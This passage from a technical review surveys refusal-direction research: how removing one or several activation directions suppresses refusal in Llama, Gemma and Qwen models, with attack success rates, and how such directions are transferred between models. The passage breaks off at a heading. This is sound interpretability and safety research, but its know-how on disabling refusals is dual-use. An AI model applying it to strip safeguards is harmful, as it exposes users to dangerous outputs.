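| Gemma 2 9B | 7 | 39 | 92 | 93 | 96 |
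| Mistral 7B with a rerouting defense | 0 | 5 | 1 | 16 | 26 |

Several directions outperformed one in every model, but the gain ranged from 6 points in Qwen2.5 3B to 73 in Llama-3 8B. Part of the gain comes from the search, since Piras and colleagues tried up to 512 combinations for each set size but report no comparable search for the best single prototype. In Gemma 2 9B, one well-chosen vector did nearly as well as the best set, so the poor result for the difference in means is weak evidence of how many dimensions refusal has in that model. The same may be true of Llama-3 8B, where Wollschläger and colleagues obtained more than 80% with one trained vector on a different benchmark.

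The selected directions were also moderately or strongly aligned with one another and with the difference in means. Piras and colleagues take this as a sign that refusal occupies a curved region, and that earlier methods were too restrictive in requiring directions to be orthogonal. A simpler explanation could also be that the directions are several imperfect estimates of one or two underlying ones.

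Llama-2 7B is the clearest case of a model that resists single-direction removal. Success keeps rising as more directions are removed, up to seven. But Arditi and colleagues found that removing one direction worked far better in the Llama-2 models without their default system prompt. The number of directions that must be removed can therefore change with a model's instructions, even when its weights stay the same.

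### Directions from a classifier

In the workshop paper *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, Winninger (2026) obtained several directions from a classifier trained on activations. RFM-AGOP stands for recursive feature machine and average gradient outer product.

The classifier f predicts whether an activation came from a harmful prompt by comparing it with known examples. A matrix M sets how much a difference in each direction counts in the comparison. After fitting f, the algorithm computes its gradient at every example, which is the direction in which the prediction changes fastest, and combines the gradients into a new matrix:

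M = (1/n) Σ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

It then refits the classifier with the new M and repeats the process a few times. The prediction is most sensitive along the eigenvectors of M with the largest eigenvalues. If a flat boundary separated harmful from harmless activations, every gradient would point the same way and M would have one important eigenvector, whereas a curved boundary produces several.

Winninger started the algorithm from a mixture of a simple linear classifier's direction and the overall spread of the activations. Starting from the linear direction alone would have kept M one-dimensional. The procedure takes seconds on a laptop, while finding a refusal cone takes hours.

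The classifier's training labels mark prompts as harmful or harmless and don't record whether the model refused. Its eigenvectors therefore describe how the model distinguishes the two kinds of prompt, and only intervention can show whether they control refusal.

### Newer models and reasoning models

Winninger ran such tests on four Qwen3 models, which can write out their reasoning before they answer, and on the older Qwen2.5 7B, which does not. The directions came from 720 matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts in four languages, with 500 of the pairs used for training. Two language models judged the replies to HarmBench requests. The table again shows attack success rates in percent.

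| Model | No removal | Difference in means | One classifier direction | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 65 | 77 | 75 | 96 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 20 | 80 | 73 | 72 | 94 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2 | 51 | 52 | 83 | 92 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0 | 7 | 20 | 62 | 73 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0 | 6 | 6 | 17 | 19 |

Removing one direction had much less effect in the larger Qwen3 models. Qwen3 8B is the best evidence here that suppressing refusal can require removing several directions, since the success rate rose from 20% to 73% as more were removed. Removing up to ten random directions had no effect on refusal in the 8B and 14B models, so general disruption does not explain the increase. In Qwen3 1.7B, however, removing random directions raised the success rate from 22% to 45%, which makes that model's results harder to interpret.

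The number of directions needed still depended on how Winninger found them. With three directions removed from Qwen3 8B, the classifier method reached 62%, the refusal cone reached 28%, and a method from Winninger's earlier forum post reached 22%. That last method groups harmful prompts by topic and computes a difference in means for each group.

Qwen3 8B has at least three useful directions by the removal test, but only one clear refusal direction by the addition test. Adding the first classifier direction reliably made the model refuse harmless prompts. Adding the second did so for some prompts but soon made the output incoherent, and adding any of the other three had little or no effect. Winninger leaves open whether this reflects an implementation error or the actual structure of refusal.

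The results for Qwen3 14B could mean that refusal depends on many more than five directions, or that the method missed the important ones. The edited model also lost accuracy on a general knowledge test. Winninger could not explain this loss and considers it a possible limitation of the method.

Reasoning may contribute to the difficulty. The directions came from the last token of the prompt, but a reasoning model can write thousands of tokens before it refuses, and Winninger has not yet studied how the subspace changes over those tokens. However, removing a single direction worked well in Qwen3 1.7B and moderately well in Qwen3 4B, so reasoning alone does not make the method fail.

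### Small models that resist removal

The opposite relation to size appears in *Refusal Structure Across Models*, an informal write-up of experiments that the author also posted to a forum. The author computed a difference in means at each layer from 1,000 matched prompt pairs, removed the vectors one at a time, and used a language model to score compliance with 100 harmful prompts. The best single vector gave these compliance scores:

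- about 96% in Qwen3 1.7B, and about 90% in Qwen 1.8B and Gemma 2B
- about 80% in Llama 3.1 8B
- about 39% in Phi-3 mini
- about 21% in Llama 3.2 1B and 15% in Llama 3.2 3B

The result for Llama 3.1 8B agrees with Maskey and colleagues, who found a large drop in refusals of harmful requests in the same model. In earlier tests posted on a forum, Winninger also found that removing a single direction could fail completely in Llama 3.2 3B.

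The author suggests that the two Llama 3.2 models spread refusal over a low-dimensional subspace. In the 1B model, removing four vectors from neighboring layers together raised compliance from 21% to 36%. This supports the idea, but the model still did not comply with most requests, so the four vectors either covered only part of the subspace or were poor estimates.

The other evidence is that the refusal vectors in Llama 3.2 1B point in different directions at different layers, while those in the later layers of Llama 3.1 8B are nearly parallel. This does not establish that refusal has several dimensions at any one layer, because a single refusal direction that rotates from layer to layer could produce equally dissimilar vectors.

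Choosing the wrong layer could also make a model seem resistant. In Llama 3.1 8B, the vector from layer 9 gave a compliance score of 79.5%, compared with 33.5% for the vector from layer 10. Steering transferred from another model worked well in Llama 3.2 3B, so a model that resists one estimated vector may still respond to another simple intervention.

### Training on varied refusals

Labunets proposes that refusal often has few dimensions because the refusals in training data begin alike. When a model trains on a refusal that starts with the token r, the gradient of the loss at its final activation is

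g = Wp − w_r

where w_r is the vector the model uses to score that token, and Wp is the average of all such vectors weighted by the model's current predictions. Training pushes the activation against g, and so toward w_r. If every refusal begins with "I", all the harmful prompts receive a push toward the same vector. With varied openings, the pushes point in different directions.

The stable rank of the list of first tokens is 1 divided by the share of refusals that begin with the most common token. It is 1 if all refusals begin with the same token and 16 if they are split evenly among 16 tokens. Later computation can reduce this diversity, so Labunets tested whether it remains in the model's activations.

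The main experiment used 40 chemistry prompts that OLMo-2 1B Instruct normally answered. Labunets trained separate copies of the model to refuse them, using refusals with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different openings, and compared the copies when each first refused at least 60% of the prompts. With more openings, the stable rank of the refusal activations rose and removing the difference in means eliminated fewer refusals. In the two conditions that Labunets followed throughout training, removal lowered the refusal rate by at most 55 percentage points with 8 openings and 37.5 points with 16.

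Because the prompts and the starting model stayed the same, this is fairly direct evidence that training data can change how well single-direction removal works. But the sample is small, and the model could already refuse before the experiment. The effect of removal also declined as training continued, so the variety of openings is not the only influence. Labunets did not remove several directions together, so it is unknown whether the surviving refusals depended on additional directions.

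A second test left the model unchanged and used nine sets of 80 harmful prompts. The reference responses in each set had between 1 and 16 different openings. Sets with more openings had higher stable rank, and removal was slightly less effective on them. This test is weaker because the sets contained different prompts, so greater prompt diversity could produce the same pattern, and because the model's own refusals were much less varied than the reference responses.

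*An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) describes models trained on extended refusals that still refused more than 90% of harmful requests after a single direction was removed. The paper attributes this to a refusal signal spread over several dimensions. However, removing the direction also made these models less coherent and damaged their general abilities more than it damaged those of the original models. So refusal may have become harder to separate from other functions without gaining many dimensions of its own.

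### Different post-training methods

In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared three ways of teaching base models to refuse. The first was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The second added written reasoning about safety to those answers. The third, ORPO, trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They applied all three to Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B, then used 256 prompt pairs to compute a difference in means for each resulting model.

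In every model family, the three methods produced different refusal directions. Those from ordinary fine-tuning and ORPO resembled each other more than either resembled the one from training with reasoning. In Llama and Qwen, the difference between harmful and harmless activations, relative to their size, peaked in the middle layers after ordinary fine-tuning or ORPO but grew gradually through the network after training with reasoning.

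The effect of steering also varied with the training method and the model family. Adding the refusal direction to Gemma at the layers where it was most prominent reduced successful jailbreaks by 18.8 percentage points after training with reasoning, and by 8 points after ordinary fine-tuning. Adding the direction to Llama quickly destroyed its accuracy on knowledge questions, while Gemma's accuracy remained stable.

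These comparisons show that post-training can change the orientation and strength of a refusal direction in models of the same family and size. They do not show whether it changes the number of dimensions, because Nguyen and colleagues computed only one direction per model. ORPO's effects may come partly from its data, because it used a different selection of prompts from the other two methods.

### Model size or training

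Winninger suggests that larger models represent complex behaviors in more dimensions. The Qwen3 results fit this, as does Wollschläger and colleagues' finding that high-dimensional refusal cones remain more effective in the larger Qwen 2.5 models. But size cannot explain the overall pattern. Arditi and colleagues suppressed refusal with one direction in models of up to 72 billion parameters, while Llama 3.2 models with one and three billion resisted. Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 8B are almost the same size, yet removing the difference-in-means direction gave an attack success rate of 65% in Qwen2.5 and 7% in Qwen3.

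Training is the better-supported explanation, since Labunets changed the effect of removing a single direction by changing only the refusals in the training data. The evidence that training changes how many directions a model relies on is less direct, because Labunets measured stable rank and the effect of single-direction removal, and the developers of the larger models changed many aspects of training at once. Size could still matter within a family, either directly or because developers train their small and large models differently.

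A better test would be to train models of several sizes on the same refusal data and remove increasing numbers of directions from each, using the same search method and test prompts throughout. Until someone does this, parameter counts are a poor guide to whether two models match. Before attempting a transfer, researchers would do better to measure how much refusal remains in each model after they remove its best single native direction.

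## How a direction is mapped from one model to another

Transferring a refusal direction through an alignment map usually takes five steps:

1. Run both models on the same texts and record their activations, usually at the last token, which is the only position that can draw on the whole prompt.
2. Choose which source layer to pair with which target layer.
3. Fit a map that predicts the target's activations from the source's.
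4. Apply the map to the direction.
5. Set the strength of the new vector in the target model.

Researchers often pair layers at the same relative depth, although *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* lets each target layer draw on several neighboring source layers. The vector's strength matters only when researchers add it to the activations. Sadeghi and Becker scaled each added vector to the length of the activation and compared vectors at strengths that produced equal side effects, measured by how much the model's predictions changed on neutral sentences.

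Most of the difficulty in transferring a direction comes from the map between the models. The type of map and the texts used to fit it determine how much of the direction is preserved and what can be concluded from a successful transfer.

### Least squares and ridge regression

Let xᵢ and yᵢ be the source and target activations for text i, each with its model's average subtracted. Least squares chooses the matrix M with the smallest total prediction error:

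minimize Σ ‖yᵢ − Mxᵢ‖²

The solution is

M = C(yx) C(xx)⁻¹

where C(xx) is the average of xᵢxᵢᵀ, which describes how the source activations vary, and C(yx) is the average of yᵢxᵢᵀ, which describes how the two models vary together.

A map between two models of width 4,096 has almost 17 million entries. With fewer texts than coordinates, C(xx) has no inverse and infinitely many maps fit the data perfectly. *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* (Huang, Huang et al., 2025) uses a pseudo-inverse, which gives the one with the smallest norm. If the texts did not vary along a source direction, this map sends that direction to zero.

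Ridge regression adds a penalty on large entries, which makes the map less sensitive to accidents of the sample:

minimize (1/n) Σ ‖yᵢ − Mxᵢ‖² + λ‖M‖²

M = C(yx) (C(xx) + λI)⁻¹

Here n is the number of texts and ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared entries of M. Sadeghi and Becker fitted ridge maps on 12,800 neutral texts and chose the penalty λ by prediction error on another 3,200.

### How a map loses minor directions

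Ridge regression shrinks some directions much more than others. Let u be a principal component of the source activations with variance v, so that C(xx)u = vu. Least squares divides by v along this component, and ridge regression divides by v + λ. Compared with least squares, ridge therefore multiplies the component by

v / (v + λ)

With λ = 1, a component of variance 9 keeps 90% of its length and a component of variance 0.25 keeps only 20%.

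Suppose a refusal direction consists of equal parts of these two components, and a least-squares map would carry both over perfectly. Ridge regression changes their proportions from 1 : 1 to 0.9 : 0.2. Lengthening the mapped direction does not restore the proportions, so its cosine similarity with the correct direction stays at 0.84. Removing the mapped direction from an activation would leave about 29% of the activation's component along the correct direction.

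The variance v along a direction depends on the texts used to fit the map. Refusal varies greatly across a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts but may hardly vary across encyclopedia sentences. A map fitted on neutral text may therefore shrink the component that the researcher wants to transfer.

Regression between leading principal components can discard such a component altogether. Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, a study of unsafe tool use, project the source activations onto their k leading components, use ridge regression to predict the target's k leading components, and convert the prediction back into target activations:

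M = P(target) B P(source)ᵀ

The columns of each P are the leading components, and B holds the regression coefficients. The first step removes any part of a direction that lies outside the source's leading components. The map can produce only directions within the target's leading components.

Bonás and colleagues fitted their maps on 1,024 benign tool-use prompts. Every map used 256 components, the largest number they tried. These components captured only 24%, 42% and 59% of the source direction's squared length in the three source models. That is well above the roughly 6% expected for a random direction in a model of width 4,096, but in two of the three models more than half was lost before the regression began. Using more components might have kept more. It is unclear how much the lost part mattered. A researcher could test this by steering the source model with the retained part alone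 and comparing the effect with that of the full direction.

### Rotations

An orthogonal map, also called a Procrustes map, preserves all lengths and angles. It can rotate or reflect the space but cannot stretch it:

minimize Σ ‖yᵢ − Qxᵢ‖², with QᵀQ = I

The solution comes from the singular value decomposition of C(yx):

C(yx) = U S Vᵀ

Q = U Vᵀ

Dropping S removes all the stretching. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) uses the same calculation within one model to align its activations in other languages with those in English. If the two models differ in width, Sadeghi and Becker use a rectangular version of Q, which preserves all lengths when the target model is wider but maps some source directions to zero when it is narrower.

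A rotation between models of equal width preserves the length of a minor direction but may map it to the wrong direction in the target model. The fit depends mainly on the directions with the most variance. If activations barely vary along a direction across the texts, it contributes so little to the fit that noise can determine where it is mapped.

Rotations predict activations less accurately than more flexible maps, but lower prediction error doesn't always mean a better map. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compares maps between models trained on different languages. The mean squared error was 0.689 for rotations and 0.439 for linear maps with an offset. But rotations did better at retrieval, which tests whether a text's mapped activation is closest to the activation of its translation. With rotations, it was closest 88.7% of the time.

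### Autoencoder maps

The maps so far are all linear. An autoencoder map uses two small neural networks instead. An encoder turns the source activation into an intermediate code, and a decoder turns the code into a prediction of the target activation. (An ordinary autoencoder reconstructs its own input.) Such a map can follow curved relations between the two spaces, but it no longer gives a direction a single counterpart. If f is the map, the shift

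f(x + r) − f(x)

depends on the activation x as well as on r. For a linear map the shift is always Mr. With an autoencoder, a researcher has to pass r through the map as though it were an activation, or calculate a separate shift at each activation.

Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, used learned maps to transfer steering vectors for two safety tasks, refusing harmful prompts and removing backdoors (hidden triggers that set off a trained behavior). They worked with Llama, Qwen and Gemma models and report that the transferred vectors changed the target models' outputs predictably on both tasks, including in transfers from smaller models to larger ones. They also found that autoencoder maps between a base model and its fine-tuned version could switch behaviors on and off.

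This is good evidence that one model's refusal vector can be useful in another, but weaker evidence that the two models represent refusal in the same way. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* argues that a flexible map can construct the target model's own refusal direction.

### Maps that rebuild the target's own direction

The objection follows from simple algebra. Suppose a researcher fits a linear map with an offset on harmful and harmless prompts, and there are fewer prompts than the source model has coordinates. The map can then usually reproduce every target activation exactly:

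M xᵢ + b = yᵢ

The same equation holds for averages. Averaging over the harmful prompts and then over the harmless ones gives

M μ(source, harmful) + b = μ(target, harmful)

M μ(source, harmless) + b = μ(target, harmless)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

M r(source) = r(target)

The transferred vector is therefore identical to the target's native difference in means, even if the two models represent refusal in unrelated ways. It would also be identical if the researcher shuffled the pairs, matching each harmful prompt in the source with a different harmful prompt in the target, because the averages would stay the same. A successful transfer would show only that the target's native direction works in the target. With more prompts or ridge regression, the match is approximate, but the same problem remains.

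A rotation is a stricter test because it has to preserve the distances between all the prompts' activations, so it can't fit the two models exactly if they arrange the prompts differently. But a rotation can still turn any single direction into any other. In a set of harmful and harmless prompts, the difference between the two groups may well be the largest difference in the activations, and the fit could line up the two refusal directions for that reason alone.

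Leaving harmful prompts out of the fitting removes this source of leakage. *Do Models Share Safety Representations?* (2026), a study of image generators, fits all its maps on benign examples and treats the rotation as a conservative baseline. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* fits its maps on one set of concepts and tests them on concepts whose words share no stem with those in the first set. As a control, it also fits a rotation on shuffled pairs.

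Harmful prompts and neutral texts both have drawbacks for fitting the map. Harmful prompts can build the target model's refusal direction into the map, while neutral texts may vary too little in refusal for the map to transfer the direction accurately.

### What happens when the fitting texts change

Huang and colleagues ran the same transfers with both kinds of text. They took vectors for eleven concepts from three chat models and moved them between models with least-squares maps. Adding one of these vectors makes a model produce harmful answers. The table gives the percentage of outputs that a classifier judged harmful.

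| Source and target | No steering | Native vector | Map fitted on harmfulness texts | Map fitted on texts for another concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B to Llama-2 7B | 0 | 96 | 96 | 94 |
| Llama 3.1 8B to Llama-2 7B | 0 | 96 | 96 | 36 |
| Llama-2 7B to Qwen2 7B | 0 | 88 | 90 | 42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B to Qwen2 7B | 0 | 88 | 88 | 32 |
| Llama-2 7B to Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 100 | 96 | 38 |
| Qwen2 7B to Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 100 | 98 | 64 |

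With maps fitted on harmfulness texts, the transferred vectors did about as well as the native ones. With maps fitted on texts about another concept, they still had a clear effect in every pair, but in five of the six pairs it was much smaller. The near-perfect scores in the fourth column may be largely due to maps that rebuilt the target's own direction. The lower scores in the last column could also be due to texts that varied too little in harmfulness to give an accurate map. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, but the last column is the better evidence that the models share something.

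Huang and colleagues argue that different concepts share one transformation, because maps fitted on different concepts' texts resembled each other far more than they resembled a random matrix. This is weak evidence, because two maps can match on the major directions, which dominate such comparisons, and still differ on a minor one that controls harmful answers.

They also transferred a vector from Qwen2 0.5B to Qwen2 7B. It produced at most 54% harmful outputs in the small model and 86% in the large one. They take this as a sign that weak models can control stronger ones. But they fitted the map on harmfulness texts, so the map may have supplied much of the direction that made the vector work better in the larger model.

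One of the eleven vectors was for refusal, but the evidence that it transfers is weak. On multiple-choice questions, the native vector raised the average probability of the refusing option in Llama-2 7B from 74% to 89%, and the transferred vectors did equally well. In written answers, even the native vectors slightly lowered the refusal score in all three models, so there was no increase in refusal for the transferred vectors to reproduce.

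Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, mapped directions between models without using prompts. A language model scores each possible next token using a vector for that token. Llama 3 models of different sizes share a vocabulary, so Lee and colleagues could pair these vectors for 100,000 tokens and fit a least-squares map from one model's vectors to the other's. They used this map to transfer steering vectors, including one for refusal, from the 1B and 3B models to the 8B model. In most cases the transferred vectors followed similar trends to the 8B model's own.

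This map never used the target's average responses to harmful prompts, so it cannot have copied them. However, the result is limited to one model family, and the refusal test again used multiple-choice questions, such as whether the model would say if there is a God or decline to answer. The method also assumes that the middle layers share the geometry of the output vocabulary. It should work best for the part of a vector that makes particular words more likely, and it could miss a part that only later layers use.

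### Why detectors and steering vectors need different rules

A researcher can use a vector w to detect a concept as well as to steer a model. A vector used for detection is called a probe, and the score wᵀx indicates whether the concept is present. Sadeghi and Becker show why probes and steering vectors must be transferred by different rules.

A steering vector r describes a movement in the source model, which the forward map turns into Mr.

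A probe has to give the same score when it reads the target's activations. This requires a reverse map, fitted to predict the source from the target:

x ≈ N y + c

Substituting this into the score gives

wᵀx ≈ wᵀ(N y + c) = (Nᵀw)ᵀy + constant

The transferred probe is therefore Nᵀw.

For example, suppose the target has the same two coordinates as the source, except that the first is twice as large, so y = (2x₁, x₂). The steering vector (1, 1) becomes (2, 1). The probe (1, 1) computes x₁ + x₂, and it must become (½, 1) to compute the same value from y. Applying the steering rule to the probe would give (2, 1), which computes 4x₁ + x₂. If the map is a rotation Q between models of equal width, the reverse map is Qᵀ, and both rules give Qw.

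The choice of rule had large effects when Sadeghi and Becker transferred truthfulness and sentiment vectors. Probes moved into their Gemma model by the correct rule kept 86% to 91% of the native probe's performance above chance, while those moved by the steering rule kept at most 17%. Steering vectors did better under the steering rule in all 12 comparisons.

Probes transferred better than steering vectors in 11 of the 12 comparisons when each was under its own rule. Part of this gap comes from the measure, because the native probes scored close to the maximum, where even a considerable loss of separation lowers the score by only a few points. On a scale without this ceiling, probes transferred better in 9 of the 12.

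The best probe was a poor steering vector for truthfulness. It discounts directions in which examples of the same kind vary widely, which improves detection but moves the vector away from the difference in means. At equal side effects, the probe changed the model's answers 21% to 64% as much as the difference in means did. A refusal direction may therefore not work in a second model even if a harm detector does.

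Sadeghi and Becker tested a vector that makes models say they don't know an answer. On questions where a model had given unstable wrong answers, transferred vectors produced 30% to 79% of the increase in such replies that the model's own vector produced. They did not test refusal of harmful requests.

Their results also suggest that a transferred direction's cosine similarity with the native direction is a poor measure of how well the transfer worked. Two sentiment vectors transferred into Gemma had similarities of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own difference-in-means vector, yet they produced 72% and 70% of that vector's steering effect. Most of Gemma's vector appears to lie along directions unrelated to sentiment, so a transferred vector can differ from it greatly and still share the part that affects sentiment.

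### Transfers to larger models

Bonás and colleagues tested their principal-component maps on unsafe tool calls, such as filtering job candidates by neighborhood. Making such calls is related to refusal but distinct from it, because a model can decline in words and still make the call. They computed a direction from how often a small model made unsafe calls, mapped it into a larger model of the same family, and added or subtracted it there. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of responses with unsafe calls.

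| Source and target | Squared length retained | Increase, transferred | Increase, native | Decrease, transferred | Decrease, native |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B to 27B | 24% | 76.0 | 0.9 | not tested | not tested |
| Ministral 3 8B to 14B | 59% | 3.6 | 7.4 | 7.7 | 2.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B to 70B | 42% | 27.5 | 76.8 | 35.2 | 29.9 |

Random directions changed the rate by no more than 1.6 points, so the transferred vectors did more than disturb the models. The maps were built using only benign prompts, so they could not have copied the target models' responses to harmful prompts.

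The table does not show whether transferred or native directions work better, because Bonás and colleagues selected a strength for each vector separately. For example, the native direction reduced unsafe calls in Ministral by 10.5 points instead of 2.8 when they applied it at the transferred vector's strength. The retained length doesn't predict the effect either, since the Qwen map kept the least of its direction and produced the largest increase.

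One control makes the Llama result harder to interpret. Bonás and colleagues computed another direction after shuffling the records of which requests had led to unsafe calls. At the same strength, this shuffled direction increased unsafe calls by 46.5 points, compared with 27.5 for the transferred direction. A vector can evidently have a large effect in this model without containing the right information about unsafe behavior. The evidence that the transferred direction has a specific effect is stronger for reducing unsafe calls, where it achieved a drop of 35.2 points, compared with 17.6 for the shuffled direction.

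The measured size of the Llama effects also depended on which language model judged the responses. With three different judges scoring the same responses, the increase was 11.4, 27.5 and 30.0 points.

### Using a direction without a map

Shnaidman and colleagues applied LLaDA's refusal direction to Llama-3 8B without a map and saw no effect. Within LLaDA, however, removing a direction found with English prompts lowered the refusal score on Chinese prompts from 97% to 1%, and removing one found with Chinese prompts lowered the score on English prompts from 86% to 3%. LLaDA processes both languages in the same residual stream, so these directions needed no map.

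The unmapped vector was effectively a random direction in Llama's 4,096-dimensional activation space. Removing a random direction from an activation reduces its squared length by only 1/4,096 on average.

Adding an unmapped vector can do more damage. Huang and colleagues transferred unmapped refusal vectors between Llama-2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which have the same width. The probability of the refusing option fell from 74% to 45% in one model and from 77% to 49% in the other. Vectors for other concepts and vectors passed through random maps also tended to push the probabilities toward 50%. This looks like general disruption, since a model choosing at random between two options would pick each one 50% of the time.

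A fairer comparison of LLaDA and Llama would first fit a map between the two models. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* did this between transformers and models without attention, and the mapped direction kept much of its effect.

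## What one transferred direction can miss

A two-dimensional toy model helps show how partial transfer caused by a poor map would differ from partial transfer caused by extra refusal directions in the target model. Its numbers are invented for illustration.

Each activation is a pair (x₁, x₂) of components along two orthogonal axes, b₁ and b₂. Harmless prompts are at (0, 0). The position of the harmful prompts and the rule for refusing them differ between versions.

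### One readout with many working directions

Suppose later layers add the two components, and the model refuses if x₁ + x₂ exceeds 5. Harmful prompts have activations at (3, 3), so the sum is 6 and the model refuses them. This is a single linear readout, because refusal depends only on the activation's component along (1, 1).

Now take any direction in the positive quadrant, r̂ = (cos θ, sin θ), with θ between 0° and 90°. Removing it from a harmful prompt leaves a sum of

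6 − 3(cos θ + sin θ)² = 3 − 3 sin 2θ

This is never more than 3, so the model always stops refusing. Adding 6 units of the same direction to a harmless prompt gives a sum of 6(cos θ + sin θ), which is never less than 6, so the model always refuses. Every direction in the quadrant passes both tests. The quadrant is therefore a two-dimensional refusal cone like those Wollschläger and colleagues found in real models, even though the toy model uses only one direction to decide whether to refuse.

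With a structure like this, a transferred vector can pass both tests even if the map is inaccurate. The edges of the quadrant are 45° from the readout direction, so a map could rotate the vector by up to 45° within the plane and the vector would still pass.

A low cosine similarity with the native direction also does not prove that a transfer failed. If the native estimate were b₁ and the transferred vector were b₂, their cosine similarity would be 0, but both would work.

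### Why dissimilar vectors can have the same effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a general version of this argument. For small steering strengths, adding a vector v changes the model's output scores by approximately

αJv

where the matrix J records how sensitive each score is to each coordinate of the activation. If Jv₀ = 0 for some other vector v₀, then v and v + v₀ have the same effect. A real model's J may have no exact solutions of this kind, because it covers tens of thousands of possible tokens. But whether the model refuses depends on much less than its full output. If refusal depends on one score, every direction at right angles to that score's gradient leaves refusal unchanged, to a first approximation.

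Venkatesh and Kurapath added random orthogonal vectors to steering vectors for five traits, including formality and sentiment. This changed the measured trait by an average of 0.12 standard deviations in a Llama model and 0.13 in a Qwen model, which they consider negligible. They also compared two ways of extracting each vector. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors had a cosine similarity of −0.54 but similar effects. This second result is harder to interpret, because partly opposed vectors would also score alike if neither had much effect.

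*What Drives Representation Steering* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) provides more direct evidence for refusal. It compared the difference-in-means vector with two trained refusal vectors in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. The cosine similarities between the vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42. Yet the connections between model components that accounted for most of one vector's effect also accounted for most of the effect of the others, while random sets of connections twice as large accounted for less than 10%. This shows that quite dissimilar refusal vectors can work mostly through the same connections, but it was not a test of transfer, because all the vectors for a model came from the same layer.

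This equivalence holds for addition but not for removal. In the toy model, (1, −1) has no effect on the sum, so adding (1, 1) + 3(1, −1) = (4, −2) raises the sum by 2, just as adding (1, 1) does. But removing (1, 1) from a harmful prompt brings the sum to 0, while removing (4, −2) leaves (1.8, 3.6), whose sum is 5.4, so the model still refuses. The irrelevant part of the vector doesn't affect the sum in addition, but it changes the direction that removal projects out, which leaves most of the component that causes refusal in place.

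### How many orthogonal directions one readout can support

A single readout cannot explain an unlimited number of orthogonal refusal directions. Let w be the readout direction, with length 1, and let r₁ to r_k be k orthonormal directions. The squares of their cosine similarities with w can add up to no more than 1:

(wᵀr₁)² + (wᵀr₂)² + … + (wᵀr_k)² ≤ 1

At least one of the directions therefore captures at most 1/k of the readout's squared length. If the activation lies along w, removing that direction leaves at least 1 − 1/k of the refusal signal.

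If the toy model has k axes and the harmful prompts' total of 6 is spread evenly over them, removing one axis leaves 6(1 − 1/k). The model stops refusing with five axes, because the remaining 4.8 is just below the threshold of 5, but it still refuses with seven, where about 5.1 remains.

The result depends on how narrowly the model refuses. If the threshold were 3 instead of 5, at most two orthogonal directions could each end refusal. One readout could explain a five-dimensional cone only if removing the weakest basis vector, and with it a fifth of the signal, were enough to stop a refusal. That seems unlikely for prompts the model refuses confidently. However, researchers usually remove a direction at every layer, which may weaken the signal more than the toy model suggests.

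Orthogonality among only two or three directions is weak evidence that they belong to separate mechanisms, so tests of independence matter. Representational independence means that removing one direction doesn't weaken another in later layers, but two independent directions can still contribute to the same decision. In the toy model, removing b₁ leaves x₂ at 3, so neither component depends on the other, but the model's decision to refuse still depends on their sum.

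### Separate triggers

Suppose instead that the model refuses if either component exceeds 4. Harmful prompts now come in two kinds, at (6, 0) and (0, 6). The axes could stand for requests about crime and requests that lack necessary information.

Removing b₁ moves the first kind to (0, 0) and leaves the second kind where it was, so the model answers half of the prompts. The average harmful prompt is at (3, 3), so the difference in means gives the direction (1, 1)/√2. Removing that direction instead turns (6, 0) into (3, −3) and (0, 6) into (−3, 3). Both are below the threshold, so removing a single direction ends refusal even though there are two triggers.

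This stops working as the number of triggers grows. With k triggers and equal numbers of each kind of prompt, removing the average direction leaves

6(1 − 1/k)

along the trigger that each prompt sets off. With three triggers the remainder is exactly 4, which is just low enough. With four it is 4.5, and the model refuses every prompt as before. A researcher who tested only the difference in means would find that removing it had no effect, although removing any one of the four trigger directions would free a quarter of the prompts.

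Adding the average direction still works with four triggers, but the added vector has to be longer. A vector of length α in that direction adds α/2 along each trigger, so α has to exceed 8. α only has to exceed 4 when the vector points along a single trigger direction.

Separate triggers also make transfer less tolerant of error. Removing the direction (cos θ, sin θ) leaves 6 sin² θ on the first kind of prompt and 6 cos² θ on the second. Both are at or below 4 only if θ is between about 35° and 55°. An error of more than 10° toward either axis would therefore leave one kind of refusal intact. The limit is higher for errors that point out of the plane, at about 35°.

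### Redundant triggers

A harmful prompt could also set off both triggers. If all harmful prompts were at (6, 6), each direction would be sufficient for refusal but not necessary, because removing either one would leave the other component at 6.

Researchers who study how model components interact know this problem well. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) describes it with logic gates and notes that backup attention heads can form an OR gate, in which any one input is enough to activate it. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes OR gates from ADDER gates, which sum their inputs' contributions. In the toy model, the single readout is an ADDER gate with a threshold, and the triggers form an OR gate.

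Chen and colleagues show that disabling components cannot recover a complete OR gate, because the remaining input keeps the output on. Restoring components in a disrupted run does recover it, because either input alone turns the output on. Removing and adding refusal directions are loosely similar to these two tests, but Chen and colleagues study connections between components rather than directions in the residual stream.

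In the joint removal experiment on Gemma 2 2B, the attack success rate rose as Wollschläger and colleagues removed more independent directions. In a pure OR gate with redundant triggers, the rate would not change until the last trigger was removed. The gradual rise fits an ADDER gate better, or triggers that respond to different prompts, and does not require several separate decisions to refuse.

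### Mapping error alone

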